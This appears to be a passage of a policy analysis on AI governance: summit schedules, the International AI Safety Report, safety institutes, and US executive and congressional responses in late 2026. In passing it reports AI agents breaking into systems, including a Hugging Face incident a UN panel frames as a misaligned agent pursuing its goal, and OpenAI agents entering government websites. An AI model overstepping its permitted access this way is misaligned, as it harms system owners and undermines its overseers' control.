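The gaps between summits have also grown, from about six and a half months to nine and then twelve, and the next gap will be sixteen. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The date was public by 6 July 2026, when Swissinfo published *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026), ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026), the government announced the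 broad outlines on 12 August, after the first disclosures but before the September resignations. Delegates will have had almost a year's notice, compared with ten weeks for Bletchley.

### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report, which has kept to its original subject. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) each nominated a member of the advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and they had full discretion over the content. Governments thus lent the report their standing without controlling its findings. Perhaps in return, the second edition makes no specific policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy (2026) notes.

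Each full edition came out shortly before a summit.

| Edition | Published | Next summit | Mentioned in that summit's text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | Seoul, the same month | Yes, by ministers, who wanted more such reports |
| First full report | 29 January 2025 | Paris, 12 days later | No |
| Updates on capabilities, then on safeguards | 15 October and 25 November 2025 | New Delhi | No |
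| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | New Delhi, 13 days later | No |

The team said the second report would inform the discussions in New Delhi, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Ministers may have read it, but their governments did not cite it. The summits had broadened to cover energy, jobs and development, while the second edition narrowed its focus to emerging risks from the most advanced systems, as the law firm Trowers & Hamlins (2026) told its clients.

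The updates were an attempt to keep up with AI, which changes faster than annual reports do. Bengio and 68 co-authors published the second update, on safeguards and risk management, in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025). In AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio said the aim was to keep giving decision-makers timely news between editions. The update found that the number of companies with a framework for managing risk had more than doubled in 2025, though nobody knew how well the frameworks worked.

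The number of officials who used any of this is unknown. Law firms summarised the second edition for regulated clients, which suggests a professional audience. CARMA's summary of press coverage in early 2026 did not mention it. The update carries a document number from Britain's technology department, so the series still depended on one government two years after Bletchley. The gap before a third edition could be long if that government lost interest, or if the team kept publishing just before summits, since a report timed for Geneva would appear about sixteen months after the second.

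The UN's scientific panel has a firmer basis because the General Assembly created it by resolution in August 2025, after governments in Paris had reaffirmed their commitment to setting it up. Bengio co-chairs the panel and chairs the safety report, so for now the two depend on some of the same people.

### The testing institutes

AI safety institutes are probably the summits' most useful product. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the time of Bletchley, and in Seoul the leaders agreed to connect such bodies in an international network, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, promised to create one in his country, as reported in Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon*. Ministers planned for the institutes to share test data and help each other write guidelines, which gives officials work to do between summits.

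In 2025 the British and American governments removed "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes, which became the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both organisations survived the renaming, which fits Peters and Hogwood's finding that governments replace agencies more often than they abandon a subject. A December 2026 bill would let CAISI limit how fast companies improve their models. Its drafters could use an existing agency, although they would have to give it powers it had never had.

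### Washington in the autumn of 2026

American officials were worried about the most capable models before the summer's disclosures. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that they had asked OpenAI to limit an early version of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, and Anthropic to restrict two of its models because of their hacking abilities. It also reports that by mid-August the White House had a framework for evaluating such models, which it decided not to publish. Government work on AI risk in Washington therefore began before the September shocks, which made it public and political.

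Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September drew an immediate response from both parties. Republican senator Ted Cruz called AI a "catastrophic risk" on a daytime talk show the next day, and Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, gave a similar warning, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026). Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026) reported that less than a week later, members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers, including some to help the industry grow. Republican senator John Kennedy had a "kill switch" bill, Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley, another Republican senator, had a safety bill. None had a date for a vote, according to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill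 on Wednesday* (2026).

Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the upcoming recess until members had passed AI safeguards, CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported on 14 September. Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). On 23 September, Sanders and Greg Casar, a House Democrat, proposed a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). On 28 September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) predicted that nothing would pass before the November elections except, possibly, a weak measure on electricity bills.

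President Trump changed position much faster than Congress did. On 14 September he called the warnings a "hoax". Five days later he announced an "AI Force", blamed Democrats for the rising concern and promised not to slow the industry down. On 29 September he signed an accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton.

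Lau and colleagues' chronology includes several possible explanations for this change besides Coxon. On 12 September Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman agreed the same day. By 25 September OpenAI's agents were known to have got into American government websites, and the company had paused training of its most capable models. An election was weeks away. The whole series of sudden events, rather than a single post on X, plausibly explains the accord, since no AI summit was scheduled between February 2026 and June 2027.

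Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. The companies promised internal controls, teams to oversee them, outside auditors and a committee to review the findings. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to make the agreement binding. The promises had no dates for two months, until the task force and the companies agreed on 3 December to deadlines for four goals of the accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies have until 31 December to hire auditors, and they set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech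 Giants Until Dec 31* (2026) notes that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline.

The bills had also become more serious. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards; CAISI could cap the growth of capabilities |
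| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | A licence before any release |
| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal standards |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with support from both parties, since Maloy is a Republican and the other two sponsors are Democrats. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

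Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. In the week that two of them appeared, much of the time members spent on AI went to questioning Nvidia's chief executive about chips diverted to China. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) predicted that the Democratic-controlled Congress convening in January would take up AI regulation.

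California did enact laws. Early in September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one bill on certifying independent evaluators of AI and another on registering AI auditors. Lau and colleagues list 13 more AI bills that Newsom signed on 30 September, including one that bars employers from relying on AI alone to dismiss workers. California's legislature finishes its session at the end of August in even-numbered years, so these bills had passed before Coxon resigned. The summer's break-ins may have helped them pass, but they reached the governor when they did because of the legislative calendar.

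### Can calendars replace shocks?

The case for scheduled events rests on their persistence. In the 32 months between the board crisis and the Hugging Face break-in, governments met three times, the experts delivered every report on time, and the institutes kept testing models, all without a shock of comparable size to force them. The summits also outlasted a change of government in both Britain and the United States.

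Critics can reply that officials kept returning to AI but not to its dangers. The ministers in Seoul set themselves a deadline for proposals on severe risk, and the Paris statement did not mention that deadline. Defenders of the summits could fairly point out that company risk frameworks multiplied in 2025, after companies made safety commitments in Seoul. New European rules on AI and imitation between competitors could also explain the growth.

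The summits seem to lack a consequence for inaction, which California's legislative process has. If the state's governor ignores a bill, it becomes law without a signature, but nothing happened to the governments that let the Seoul deadline pass. Adler and Wilkerson found the same difference between expiring laws and other business in Congress.

The opposing view is that a series of summits cannot replace shocks, because each host chooses the theme and novelty wears off. The summit titles changed from Safety to Action to Impact, and "risk" disappeared from the texts, which supports the point about hosts. Hosts have good reason to change the theme, since a country without a leading AI company has more to gain from cheap access and investment than from discussing how American companies control their models.

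There is less evidence for the claim about novelty. Nobody has published comparable counts of coverage for the four summits, and German newspapers gave climate conferences more space in the conferences' third decade than in their first. Politics may also explain the drift better than boredom does, since Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit. But that is little defence of the summits, because if their agenda follows the priorities of the largest governments, they will be weakest on AI risk when those governments don't want to discuss it.

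A third view is that shocks create urgency and scheduled events offer an occasion to act on it. The best example is the UN Scientific Panel on AI, which released its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face incident, on 21 September, while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. According to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the incident combined three conditions that researchers had warned about: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it found that stopping this incident gave no assurance that more capable agents could be stopped.

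Two days later the panel's co-chair told the Security Council that the world was at "a moment of global awakening" (Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). The panel's brief came 67 days after the first disclosure. In 2023, when no such body existed, the Bletchley summit opened 155 days after the extinction statement. The break-in gave the panel an incident to assess, and because the panel already existed, governments did not have to find 40 experts first.

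The accord is the main evidence against the view that summits prepared governments to respond to later shocks. The White House and six companies reached it 21 days after Coxon's resignation, without a summit, a UN body or a scientific report. Trump then put an intelligence official in charge of a new task force. If the view were right, governments should have turned to the people and institutions that the summits had built up, and the president mostly did not. The SAFE AI Act supports the view, since its drafters gave CAISI a central role. The evidence from Washington is therefore mixed and will remain so until Congress passes legislation.

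Timing also makes it hard for summits to make use of shocks. If attention to a shock halves every two weeks, a sixteenth of the peak is left after eight weeks. Suppose a summit can make use of a shock only if the summit opens within those eight weeks, and that shocks arrive at random. A shock in the 201 days between Bletchley and Seoul then had about a 28 percent chance of falling close enough to Seoul. For the 490 days between New Delhi and Geneva, the chance is about 11 percent. Coxon resigned 286 days before the Geneva summit opens, well outside the eight weeks.

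The political calendar can also hinder government action. In September 2026 the approaching recess and elections gave Congress a reason to leave just when its members were most alarmed. Sanders told CNN that AI had become a major campaign issue, and the new Congress will start with bills already written, so the elections may still help.

Shocks can lead to new scheduled dates. The summer's incidents led to the task force's December and January deadlines, just as the alarm of 2023 led to the summit series. The deadlines are closer together than the summits and concern specific duties, so reporters and members of Congress can check whether each company has hired its auditor. As with the thresholds promised in Seoul, however, there is no penalty for missing them.
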